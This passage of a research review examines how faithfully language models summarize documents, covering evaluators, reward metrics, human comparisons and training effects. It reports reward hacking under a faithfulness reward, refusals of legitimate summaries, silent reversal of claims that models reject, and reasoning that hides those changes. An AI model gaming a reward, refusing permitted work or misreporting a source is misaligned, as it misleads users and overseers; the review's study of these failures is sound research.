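Some evidence comes from summaries written by language models. For *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B marked unsupported passages in the output of three models, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Qwen marked nothing in 17 of 30 summaries, and most of the passages it marked in the others were real errors. It rarely missed errors, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. *LongNovel* (2026) is a harder test that uses summaries of long novels. A detector gets credit only if it judges both summaries in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

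None of these results shows how often a prompted evaluator misses errors by the strongest models of late 2026. Good performance on older summaries is weak evidence that an evaluator will catch those errors, because detectors have lost accuracy before when summarizers improved. An evaluator may also have learned the same information in training as the summarizer, and so accept a statement that the source doesn't support.

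### Metrics as training rewards

Developers also use faithfulness metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model generates several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any flaw in the metric, including the high entailment scores for copied text that Maynez and colleagues had warned about.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show this happening in a related task, writing long answers from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of sentences that a version of MiniCheck judged supported:

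$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and original sentences that have support. In one set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of original ones were unsupported. At those rates, a model that went from copying no sentences to copying half of them would raise its reward from 87.8% to 93.0%, even though its original sentences were no more accurate.

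They trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward, first alone and then with one of two common safeguards:

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Answer length (words) | Refusals | Exact match with expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
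| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model scored almost perfectly by writing very short, mostly copied answers. When the researchers penalized copying, it refused to answer most questions.

Pham and colleagues then trained models by rewarding individual sentences. A sentence earned credit only if the passages supported it, the model had not copied it, and it added information beyond the question. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate in uncopied sentences fell by 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences. Two language-model judges rated the answers about as good overall as those from the same models before this training.

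QA signals have a different weakness as rewards. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, train a model to keep a running summary of a long document or conversation. The reward measures how much the summary $z$ helps a second model predict the answers $Y$ to later questions:

$$r=\log\frac{q(Y\mid z)}{q(Y)}$$

Like QuestEval's recall, this reward gives credit for useful content whether or not the source supports it. Jeong and colleagues argue that a model could score well by inventing plausible text that points to the answers, so they add a second reward for summaries that carry information about the text the model has just read.

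Combining metrics may make a reward harder to exploit. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) scored pairs of summaries with SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity, then trained models to prefer the better summary, using only pairs on which both metrics agreed. The summaries in each pair were similarly worded, so differences in style or copying were less likely to affect which one scored higher. They left out QA-based metrics, which take more computation and need a suitable question generator. They report better factuality for models ranging from BART to a small version of DeepSeek-R1, but they measured it mainly with other automatic evaluators, including AlignScore and FactCC, which may share some of SummaC's biases.

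Training for faithfulness may help stronger models less. In *GRACE* (2026), which concerns reasoning from supplied texts, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model only to answer correctly lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps raised it to 74.6. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the added reward raised the score only from 76.1 to 79.1. *TrueBrief* shows a similar pattern in summarization. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 for faithfulness after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.77 after *TrueBrief*'s training on planted errors. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.96 with either method.

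## How faithful are the summaries of instruction-tuned models?

By 2022, instruction-tuned models did better than fine-tuned summarizers on news, and researchers began to ask whether they also did better than people. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) reported that annotators preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, and concluded that most conventional summarization research was no longer necessary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu et al., June 2026) disagreed, because it found human summaries more faithful than those of five much newer models. The two studies used very different documents and human summaries, which could explain much of the conflict.

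### GPT-4 against ready-made human summaries

Pu and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarizing single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogue and computer code, and summarizing English news in Chinese. For each task they collected 50 items created after the models' training data ended. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries two at a time, and consistently preferred the language models' summaries to those by humans and by fine-tuned summarizers. The students' agreement with each other was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56.

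Those comparisons were about overall quality. Pu and colleagues then had annotators count the unsupported statements in the summaries by GPT-4 and by people:

| Task | GPT-4: unsupported statements | GPT-4: share extrinsic | Human: unsupported statements | Human: share extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 50% | 13 | 62% |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 40% | 62 | 73% |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 38% | 15 | 33% |
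| Dialogue | 5 | 40% | 15 | 53% |
| Code | 9 | 33% | 46 | 89% |

The human summaries had 151 unsupported statements and GPT-4's had 43. But 108 of the 151 came from two tasks, summarizing code and summarizing groups of articles. On the other three tasks, the human summaries had 43 and GPT-4's had 29. The human summaries for the Chinese task were also partly machine-generated, because Pu and colleagues translated English summaries with Google Translate and had a student correct the translations.

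Multiplying the counts by the shares gives about 107 extrinsic errors in the human summaries and 17 in GPT-4's. The totals for intrinsic errors are much closer, at about 44 and 26. Most of the extra errors in the human summaries therefore involved material from outside the source, and the published counts do not separate true additions from false ones. They also do not adjust for length, although longer summaries have more room for errors.

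Pu and colleagues built their news and dialogue datasets the same way as older ones such as CNN/DailyMail, so the human summaries were the kind that editors publish alongside a text. The writers had not been instructed to use only information from the text. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) warn in the journal version of their news benchmark that such low-quality references led earlier studies to underestimate human performance.

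### The 2026 comparison

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026. They chose five datasets, most of them far from short news:

| Dataset | Source document | Human summary | Documents judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 300 |
| SciNews | Research papers | News reports for general readers | 300 |
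| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | A single combined summary | 200 |
| VISTA | Recorded research talks | The abstract of the paper | 300 |
| EurLexSum | EU legislation in 24 languages | Official summaries | 720 |

Three crowd workers judged six summaries of each document, one written by a person and five by models, without knowing that any were human-written. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. Of 787 applicants, 167 passed the entry test, which required their ratings to agree with those of subject experts. The workers agreed well on faithfulness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.78.

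The human summary ranked above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. People also rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries for coherence.

The five models also served as judges, and they too favored the human summaries, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues left out each model's judgments of its own summaries. When they included them, the human lead over Claude in faithfulness shrank from 0.49 points to 0.26.

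Liu and colleagues also used four automatic checkers that split a summary into claims and search for evidence for each. In the main test, the evidence could come from either the source document or web pages, so the scores mix faithfulness with factuality. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than model summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. A second run, which accepted evidence only from the source document, is the better test of faithfulness.

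The table shows those source-only scores beside the human annotators' ratings. It also includes an experiment in which 81 crowd workers wrote 120 new summaries without AI tools, following the instructions given to the models. The rating columns show how far human summaries led the average of the five models in faithfulness, based on 24 documents per dataset.

| Dataset | Lead in ratings, original human summaries | Lead in ratings, new human summaries | Source-only score, original human summaries | Source-only score, average of five models |
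|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| SciNews | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| VISTA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EurLexSum | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.850 | 0.787 |

The new summaries had a larger lead on every dataset, so the original result is unlikely to have depended on unusually good references. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' possible exposure to the original references in training had made the human lead look smaller than it was.

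On SciNews, the annotators rated the journalists' reports more faithful than the models' summaries, but the source-only checkers marked the reports down for including what Liu and colleagues consider accurate background. If they are right, the annotators either accepted that background or did not notice that the paper lacked it, so their ratings may follow a more tolerant standard than strict faithfulness to the source.

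If the source-only scores are accurate, 21% to 27% of the models' claims lacked support. However, GPT-5.4 extracted and judged the claims in all four checkers, so any systematic mistake it made would affect every score. The comparison between writers is more reliable than the absolute scores, although some of the claims GPT-5.4 judged were its own.

Another doubt is whether the annotators read the longest novels in full. Some run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters, which would take over three hours to read even at 500 characters a minute. The workers who wrote new summaries had two hours per document, including the writing, and the annotators had to check six summaries against the same text. The annotators' agreement shows that they used the scale in similar ways, but they could all have missed an error that only a full reading would expose.

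Better prompts reduced the human lead but did not eliminate it. On 120 documents, human summaries beat the average model on faithfulness 74% of the time when the prompt was a single sentence, and 68% of the time with the main study's detailed instructions. Asking the models to list the key claims and their evidence before writing lowered this to 65%, and having them check and revise a draft lowered it to 64%.

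### Why the two studies disagree

Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favored the models because annotators reward smooth writing when they give an overall verdict. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, since their win rates also come from overall rankings, and human-written summaries won those too. Rating faithfulness and informativeness separately may still have led their annotators to give these qualities more weight in the ranking. The students who compared summaries for Pu and colleagues were not asked for separate ratings.

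The length of the source documents probably mattered more. When Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into thirds by length, the model judges rated the human-written summaries more faithful by 0.26 points for the shortest papers, 0.35 for the middle third and 0.57 for the longest. Pu and colleagues had noted that most datasets used short documents, and called for tests on longer ones such as books.

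The human summaries also differed. Those against which GPT-4 did best contained many details that were not in the source, and the SciNews reports have the same weakness when checkers can use only the source. On the other four datasets in the 2026 study, human summaries scored higher even under this restriction.

So GPT-4's summaries may have contained fewer unsupported statements than ready-made human summaries of fairly short texts, while newer models still do worse than people on long, specialized documents. A direct test would compare current models with specially commissioned human summaries of short news articles. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison only with models from 2022 and earlier, and the best of those were about as faithful as the freelance writers. The two conflicting studies share no models, documents or annotators, so their results don't suggest that models became less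 faithful between 2023 and 2026.

### Vectara's error rates

Neither study gives the share of a model's summaries that contain an error. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* has published such a figure for many models since 2023. Each model summarizes the same private collection of articles, with instructions to use only the passage and make no inferences. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives every summary a score from 0 to 1, and the published "hallucination rate" is the share that score below 0.5. Refusals to summarize do not count as errors, so Vectara also reports how often each model answers.

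By 2025 the best models had such similar scores on the old articles that the test no longer separated them. Vectara replaced the articles late that year, just after Gemini 3 Pro came out. On the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, and versions of Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model than Flash-Lite, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These rates date from the launch of the new test, so they cover no model from 2026.

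Rates were generally much higher than on the old leaderboard, but the models had not become worse. The collection grew from about 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, with some as long as 32,000 tokens (words and word pieces). About half of the articles are complex, such as a passage from a technical manual on how an electronic device's pin settings determine its startup sequence. Vectara reports that rates are higher on complex articles and generally rise with length. It also revised the prompt, which now limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.

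Longer articles can raise the rate even if a model is no more likely to get any single claim wrong, because their summaries tend to contain more claims and one error is enough for a summary to count as unfaithful. The larger collection makes the rate more precise but does not by itself raise it. At a rate of 3.3%, the margin of sampling error is about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 articles and 0.4 with 7,700.

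The detector's false alarms are a larger source of uncertainty than sampling, though, because the published rate includes them. They matter most when unfaithful summaries are rare. If 3% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the published rate is 12.1%.

The detector flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so it rarely flags that model's faithful ones. It may flag another model's faithful summaries more often, for example if that model rewords more heavily or draws reasonable inferences. Two equally faithful models would then get different rates. A model could also get a low rate because the detector misses its errors. HHEM's ranking of the models in FaithBench often differed from the annotators' ranking.

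Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects unsupported statements, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. Outsiders cannot check the detector's results because the articles are private, which also prevents developers from training on them. The leaderboard is most useful for finding large differences between models given the same prompt, but its rates are weak evidence of how often a reader would find an error.

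### Errors that sound right

Most summaries by the early XSum-trained systems contained extrinsic errors, often invented names or dates. Such errors were much rarer in GPT-4's summaries. Pu and colleagues counted 17 in 250 summaries, so at most 7% of the summaries contained one. GPT-4's other 26 errors, 60% of its total, were intrinsic, meaning that they misrepresented something in the source. The shift toward intrinsic errors is clearest in comparison with the XSum-trained systems, because most of BART's errors on CNN/DailyMail were already intrinsic.

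Liu and colleagues give examples from newer models. They asked each of the five to write an abstract of their own paper, which no model could have seen in training, and compared the results with the text. They found at least one error in every abstract and eight in total, including these seven:

| Model | In the model's abstract | In the paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Claude came closest to the human summaries in the human ratings | GPT-5.4 came closest |
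| GPT-5.4 | The study corrected for judges' preference for long summaries | It corrected for the order in which judges saw the summaries |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cohen's kappa measured agreement | Krippendorff's alpha measured agreement |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight linguistic measures | Seven |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A checker called FactCheck | FaStFact |
| Qwen3.5 | The gap was widest on the checker SAFE, at 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.13 across all four checkers |
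| Kimi K2.5 | GPT and Claude wrote most alike | No pair named as most alike |

A reader who knows the field would miss most of these errors. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement, judges have a well-known bias toward long text, and FactCheck is a believable name for a fact-checking program. In several cases the model seems to have written what papers of this kind usually contain. The "Pat Lally" summary of an actor's death contained similar errors, but its invented first name and age were easier to find because nothing in the article corresponded to them.

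The eighth case shows how hard such errors can be to label. Gemini wrote that including the judges' verdicts on their own summaries mainly inflated the models' scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as the reverse of their finding that the inflation affected coherence and conciseness. Their figures partly support Gemini. Including those verdicts narrowed the average human lead by 0.14 points for faithfulness, 0.08 for coherence, 0.07 for conciseness and 0.06 for informativeness. The models overtook the humans only on coherence and conciseness, where the human lead had been small.

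One document is far too small a sample to estimate an error rate, and the people who wrote the paper also judged the abstracts. But Liu and colleagues report the same kinds of distortion more generally, including altered quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. They find these distortions especially common in claims that combine several parts of a source.

A summary can also mislead by dropping a limit on a claim. For example, a trial might find that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over 60 during an eight-week study, and the summary might say that the drug lowers blood pressure. A search for unfamiliar names or numbers would miss the error, because every word of the summary has a counterpart in the source. The summary is still unfaithful under the strict standard, because a result for 40 older men does not imply the same result for patients in general.

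*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna et al., 2024) examined summaries by two older models, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL. In comments, some annotators reported summaries that contained no clear misreading of the source but left a misleading overall impression, for example by generalizing from a specific finding. These errors did not obviously fit either of the usual categories, intrinsic and extrinsic.

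For SciNews, Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by prompting the models to keep cautious wording, such as "may be associated with" instead of "causes", and to preserve sample sizes and measures of uncertainty. The human summaries were still rated clearly more faithful on that dataset, but the ratings do not show how much of the gap came from lost qualifications.

### News, law and medicine

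Ramprasad and colleagues found that both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL wrote a larger share of unsupported sentences when summarizing news than when summarizing specialized documents, though one might expect the reverse. Each model summarized 50 news articles, 50 US legislative bills and 50 medical papers. Two experts in each field marked the sentences that the source did not support (linguists for news, attorneys for bills and doctors for medical papers).

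News summaries also had more extrinsic errors, whereas errors in summaries of bills and medical papers were more often misstatements of the source. Ramprasad and colleagues suspect that the models added more to news summaries because they had learned more about the topics in training. To test this, they gave each model only a document's title and asked for an overview of the topic. The overviews matched the real documents most closely for news. This fits the explanation but does not show that the extra knowledge caused the errors.

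Copying may also explain the result, since the models copied most from the medical papers and so had less room for invention. Those papers may also have been unusually easy, because Ramprasad and colleagues could use only documents shorter than 4,096 tokens. Only about 200 medical papers met that limit, compared with 22,000 news articles. Their result is therefore compatible with Vectara's higher rates on complex and long articles.

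Among newer models, the 2026 study found only modest differences between fields. The five models' average source-only score ranged from 0.734 for research talks to 0.787 for EU legislation. News, where several sources covered the same event, fell in between at 0.751. Within EU legislation, scores varied by language, which Liu and colleagues link broadly to how much text is available in each language.

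These differences could come partly from the automatic metrics. On the summaries that Ramprasad and colleagues collected, QAFactEval's rank correlation with the experts' judgments was 0.58 for news, 0.27 for bills and 0.09 for medical papers. For the convolutional version of SummaC, the correlations were 0.59, 0.30 and 0.06. The medical summaries contained few errors, which makes a high correlation hard to achieve, but the drop on bills suggests that metrics developed on news work less well elsewhere. When a metric finds few errors in a model's summaries of legal or medical text, people who know the field therefore need to confirm the result.

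## What new causes of unfaithfulness came with instruction tuning?

Fine-tuned summarizers learned to imitate reference summaries and mostly read short texts. Developers of instruction-tuned models also train them to give answers that people prefer and to handle harmful content carefully. These models can read far longer documents, and many reason before they write. Each change could cause errors that researchers before 2022 had little reason to study.

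### Claims that a model rejects

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still report a document's main claim when it conflicts with what they learned in training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair differ only in one claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the first document advises parents to put infants to sleep on their backs, and the second advises putting them on their stomachs "for the deepest and safest sleep".

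Each model summarized every document in one sentence, and a second language model labeled the summaries. On a sample of 100, its verdicts of faithful or unfaithful always matched the majority of five human annotators. The main measure is

$$\text{gap}=F_{\text{accepted}}-F_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here $F$ is the percentage of documents a model summarized faithfully, calculated separately for claims the researchers expected models to accept and claims they expected models to reject.

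They tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models, some from different stages of the same model's training. All 22 had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The table shows six of them, with the last three columns giving the gap for each kind of claim:

| Model | Faithful, accepted claim | Faithful, rejected claim | Gap | Harmful or prejudiced claims | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions |
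|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 | -3.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 64.8 | 19.4 | -0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 58.0 | 32.7 | -0.3 |

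Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment training, which includes teaching models to avoid harm. The large gaps on harmful claims fit this explanation, but the average gap on facts and mathematics was still 16.8 points. A wrong integral is not harmful, so those errors look more like ordinary conflicts with parametric knowledge.

The researchers attribute the near-zero gap on contested questions to models having no confident view of them. That explanation is doubtful for some of the claims, such as one that dismisses the Armenian genocide as exaggerated for political purposes.

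They also report that more capable models have larger gaps. This holds for the two Llama models. But DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, had a smaller gap than the larger Llama, so size alone cannot explain the gaps.

### Hedges, refusals and reversals

Some of the failures would not mislead a reader. Under the labeling rules, a summary is unfaithful if it says a study "claims" something the document says it "confirmed", or if it adds "according to the document", though "claims" is acceptable when a separate note says the statement is wrong. Because the same rules apply to both versions of a document, strict labeling alone cannot create a gap between them, but it can make a slight change of tone look as serious as a reversal.

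Refusals also count as failures. Claude refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents with harmful or prejudiced claims that it was expected to reject. It reversed the claim without saying so in only 1.3%. On false facts and mathematics, it often reported the claim and then added a correction. Refusals and these corrections together account for about three-quarters of its failures. Excluding refusals, as Vectara does, would roughly halve Claude's gap, to 16 points.

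Other models did mislead. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 reversed 46.9% of the harmful or prejudiced claims without noting the change. GPT-4o did so less often, but it once summarized a study supporting the claim that radiation is immediately deadly at any dose as "refuting" that claim, even though its instructions were to report only what was in the document.

Such reversals almost disappeared on real text. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation and counted 37% to 46% of the summaries as unfaithful. Most of these were hedged, which is a reasonable way to report an anonymous post. Counting hedged summaries as faithful lowers the rates to between 5% and 19%. The posts averaged 38 words, so the results are a poor guide to how models handle long documents.

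### What preference training changed

Developers usually begin instruction tuning by training a model to imitate example responses. They then often use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^{+}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(y^{-}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

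Here $x$ is the prompt, including any document, $y^{+}$ is the preferred response and $y^{-}$ is the rejected one. $P$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $P_0$ is the probability under the model before this stage. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model responds to the preferences. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. As in earlier training on human preferences, whether the document supports a response affects training only if it influenced which response was preferred.

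Zahraei and colleagues could measure the gap after each training stage for two model families. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

| Model | After example responses | After DPO | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
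| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled after DPO in all four models. In the larger Tulu model, silent reversals of harmful or prejudiced claims rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

The researchers propose that training on the preference data discourages faithful summaries of harmful documents. A faithful summary of the document about infant sleep repeats dangerous advice, so someone choosing the less harmful response might prefer a summary that reverses the advice. This is plausible, but they do not show that the training data contains examples like this.

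They did test a reward model released with Tulu 3, which scores responses according to learned preferences. It still scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs about harmful or prejudiced claims, compared with 97.4% of pairs about contested questions. For false claims about everyday facts, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, it scored the faithful response higher in only 23.1% of pairs. This suggests that it sometimes rewards a true statement even when the task is to report a false one.

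Zahraei and colleagues provide stronger evidence about safety data from a controlled experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Tulu 3's method, once on all the data and once without the examples of safety behavior. In the second run, they repeated some of the remaining examples so that both runs had the same amount of training.

| Training | Gap, harmful or prejudiced claims | Gap, facts and mathematics | Overall gap |
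|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Example responses, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data reduced the gap on harmful or prejudiced claims after DPO by 7.5 points, but about four-fifths of that gap remained, and the overall gap barely changed. These figures suggest that safety data is a contributing cause of unfaithfulness on harmful topics, although the researchers call it a primary driver. The filter may have missed some examples, but it removed enough to cut the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. Even without the safety data, DPO more than doubled the overall gap, so something else in the preference data or the method must also contribute.

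In another experiment, they replaced the usual preference data with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a claim the model was expected to reject. The gap after this training was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points after ordinary DPO but still larger than the 6.3 points before either kind of DPO. They did not test how the change affected the model's safety or other abilities.

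A simpler remedy is to tell the model to report only what the document states and add no opinion. This raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on rejected claims from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%, but Claude's only from 66.7% to 75.5%. The faithfulness of a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Before, it had often reported a prejudiced claim accurately and added a separate warning, which the instruction prohibited.

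### Rewards for guessing

Preference training may also affect how confidently a model writes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit people's preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Models add hedges to claims they reject, but their summaries can also lose cautious wording, and this preference could be one reason. However, the argument is about answers in general and does not prove this for summaries.

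Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward models for guessing. These tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

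They suggest deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence level stated in the question. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the average score from guessing is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Their main mathematical result about facts is that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when recalling them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer those it has never seen, and the share seen once indicates how many those are. This limit does not apply to a summarizer when the document gives the date.

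Kalai and colleagues treat errors about information in the prompt differently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the word has only one. They attribute the error to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives text in chunks instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

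Rewards for guessing therefore mainly explain errors of recall. They could still contribute to unfaithful summaries when the document omits a detail that readers expect, or when the model has read a detail but cannot retrieve it reliably. When Claude replaced Krippendorff's alpha with Cohen's kappa, for example, it could have been supplying the most likely answer out of habit or misreading the paper. Unlike a test-taker, a summarizer can often leave out an uncertain detail without the reader noticing.

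### Position in a long document

Language models often make less use of information in the middle of a long text. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested whether summaries are also less faithful to that part. They had models summarize sets of documents, or papers divided into sections, and used MiniCheck to compare each summary sentence with every document or section. They matched each sentence to the document or section that supported it best, so that a summary would not lose points for leaving one out.

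On four of six datasets, most models' summaries were more faithful to the beginning and end of the source than to the middle. But one Mixtral model strongly favored the beginning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the middle of a collection of 100 documents.

To test the effect of position directly, the researchers moved the most important parts to the beginning, middle or end and had GPT-4o summarize the text again. The table shows the average MiniCheck scores:

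| Source | Original order | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Other scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Groups of news articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Groups of scientific abstracts | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Collections of 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The worst position for important material depends on the source. The middle was the worst in only two of the five datasets, where the clearest drop was about six points. In the two sets of papers, the middle was slightly better than the other positions. In the largest collections, which average about 88,000 words, the score was 22 points higher when the important documents came last than when they came first.

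Input length may help explain this. When Wan and colleagues added sections of scientific papers to the input one at a time, faithfulness first declined and then improved. They suggest that beyond a certain length, the model shifts its focus to the end of the input.

Asking GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or end generally improved faithfulness to that part, but asking it to focus on the middle worked less reliably. More elaborate methods made the summaries less faithful than the ordinary prompt did: summarizing each part separately and merging the results, updating a running summary after each part, and combining summaries made with the parts in different orders. The running summary tended to stay faithful only to the first or last part.

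All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and MiniCheck has known weaknesses. The 2026 study found that human writers' lead in faithfulness grew with the length of a paper, so length still matters, but it does not show whether models still do worse on the middle of a text.

### Reasoning before summarizing

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, also found problems with summarizing a text in parts. According to one article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks, two to three inches was the best length for cooking, but raw pieces could be longer. When GPT-4.1 summarized sections separately before combining them, it applied the two-to-three-inch rule to all the sticks. The summary from the ordinary prompt kept the condition about cooking.

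One study compared three models that reason internally (o1, o3 and GPT-5) with GPT-4.1 prompted to reason or revise in eight different ways, using 100 documents from each of eight datasets. The reasoning models had the highest scores on SummaC and AlignScore, especially for long documents. In a human evaluation of five systems, GPT-5 was rated 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.98 when it first extracted important sentences. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than its reasoning, and the reasoning models also copied relatively heavily from the source documents, so neither result isolates the effect of reasoning.

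Changing how much a single model reasons is a better test. As Yuan and Zhang increased GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to high on three datasets, both faithfulness scores fell while ROUGE stayed about the same. They suggest the model was "over-thinking" the source.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized scientific papers, its AlignScore rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024. Its SummaC score stayed at 0.48, then rose to 0.53. Both metrics can respond to changes in wording that do not affect faithfulness, and people did not rate the summaries at each level of reasoning. These results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning improves faithfulness, but they are only weak evidence that it does harm.

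Zahraei and colleagues also asked their models to think step by step before summarizing. This widened the gap between accepted and rejected claims in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, and the larger Llama model's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But silent reversals of harmful or prejudiced claims, the worst kind of failure, fell from 14.5% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and from 46.9% to 22.3% for the DPO checkpoint of the larger Tulu model.

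Claude reacted most strongly. With step-by-step reasoning, it faithfully reported only 10.3% of the rejected claims and 42.4% of the accepted ones, and it often described the document as fictional or fabricated. The documents were fabricated for the test, so this suspicion may be less common with genuine sources. On the Reddit posts, step-by-step reasoning made all seven models more faithful, reducing the average failure rate from 40.9% to 30.5%.

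The written reasoning did not always show what the model was changing. For 13.4% of the documents with rejected claims, GPT-4o's reasoning covered matters such as the document's structure without mentioning that the summary would alter or weaken the claim. A reader would have to compare the summary with the document to find the change. Claude more often argued openly that the source was misinformation and used that to justify not reporting it.
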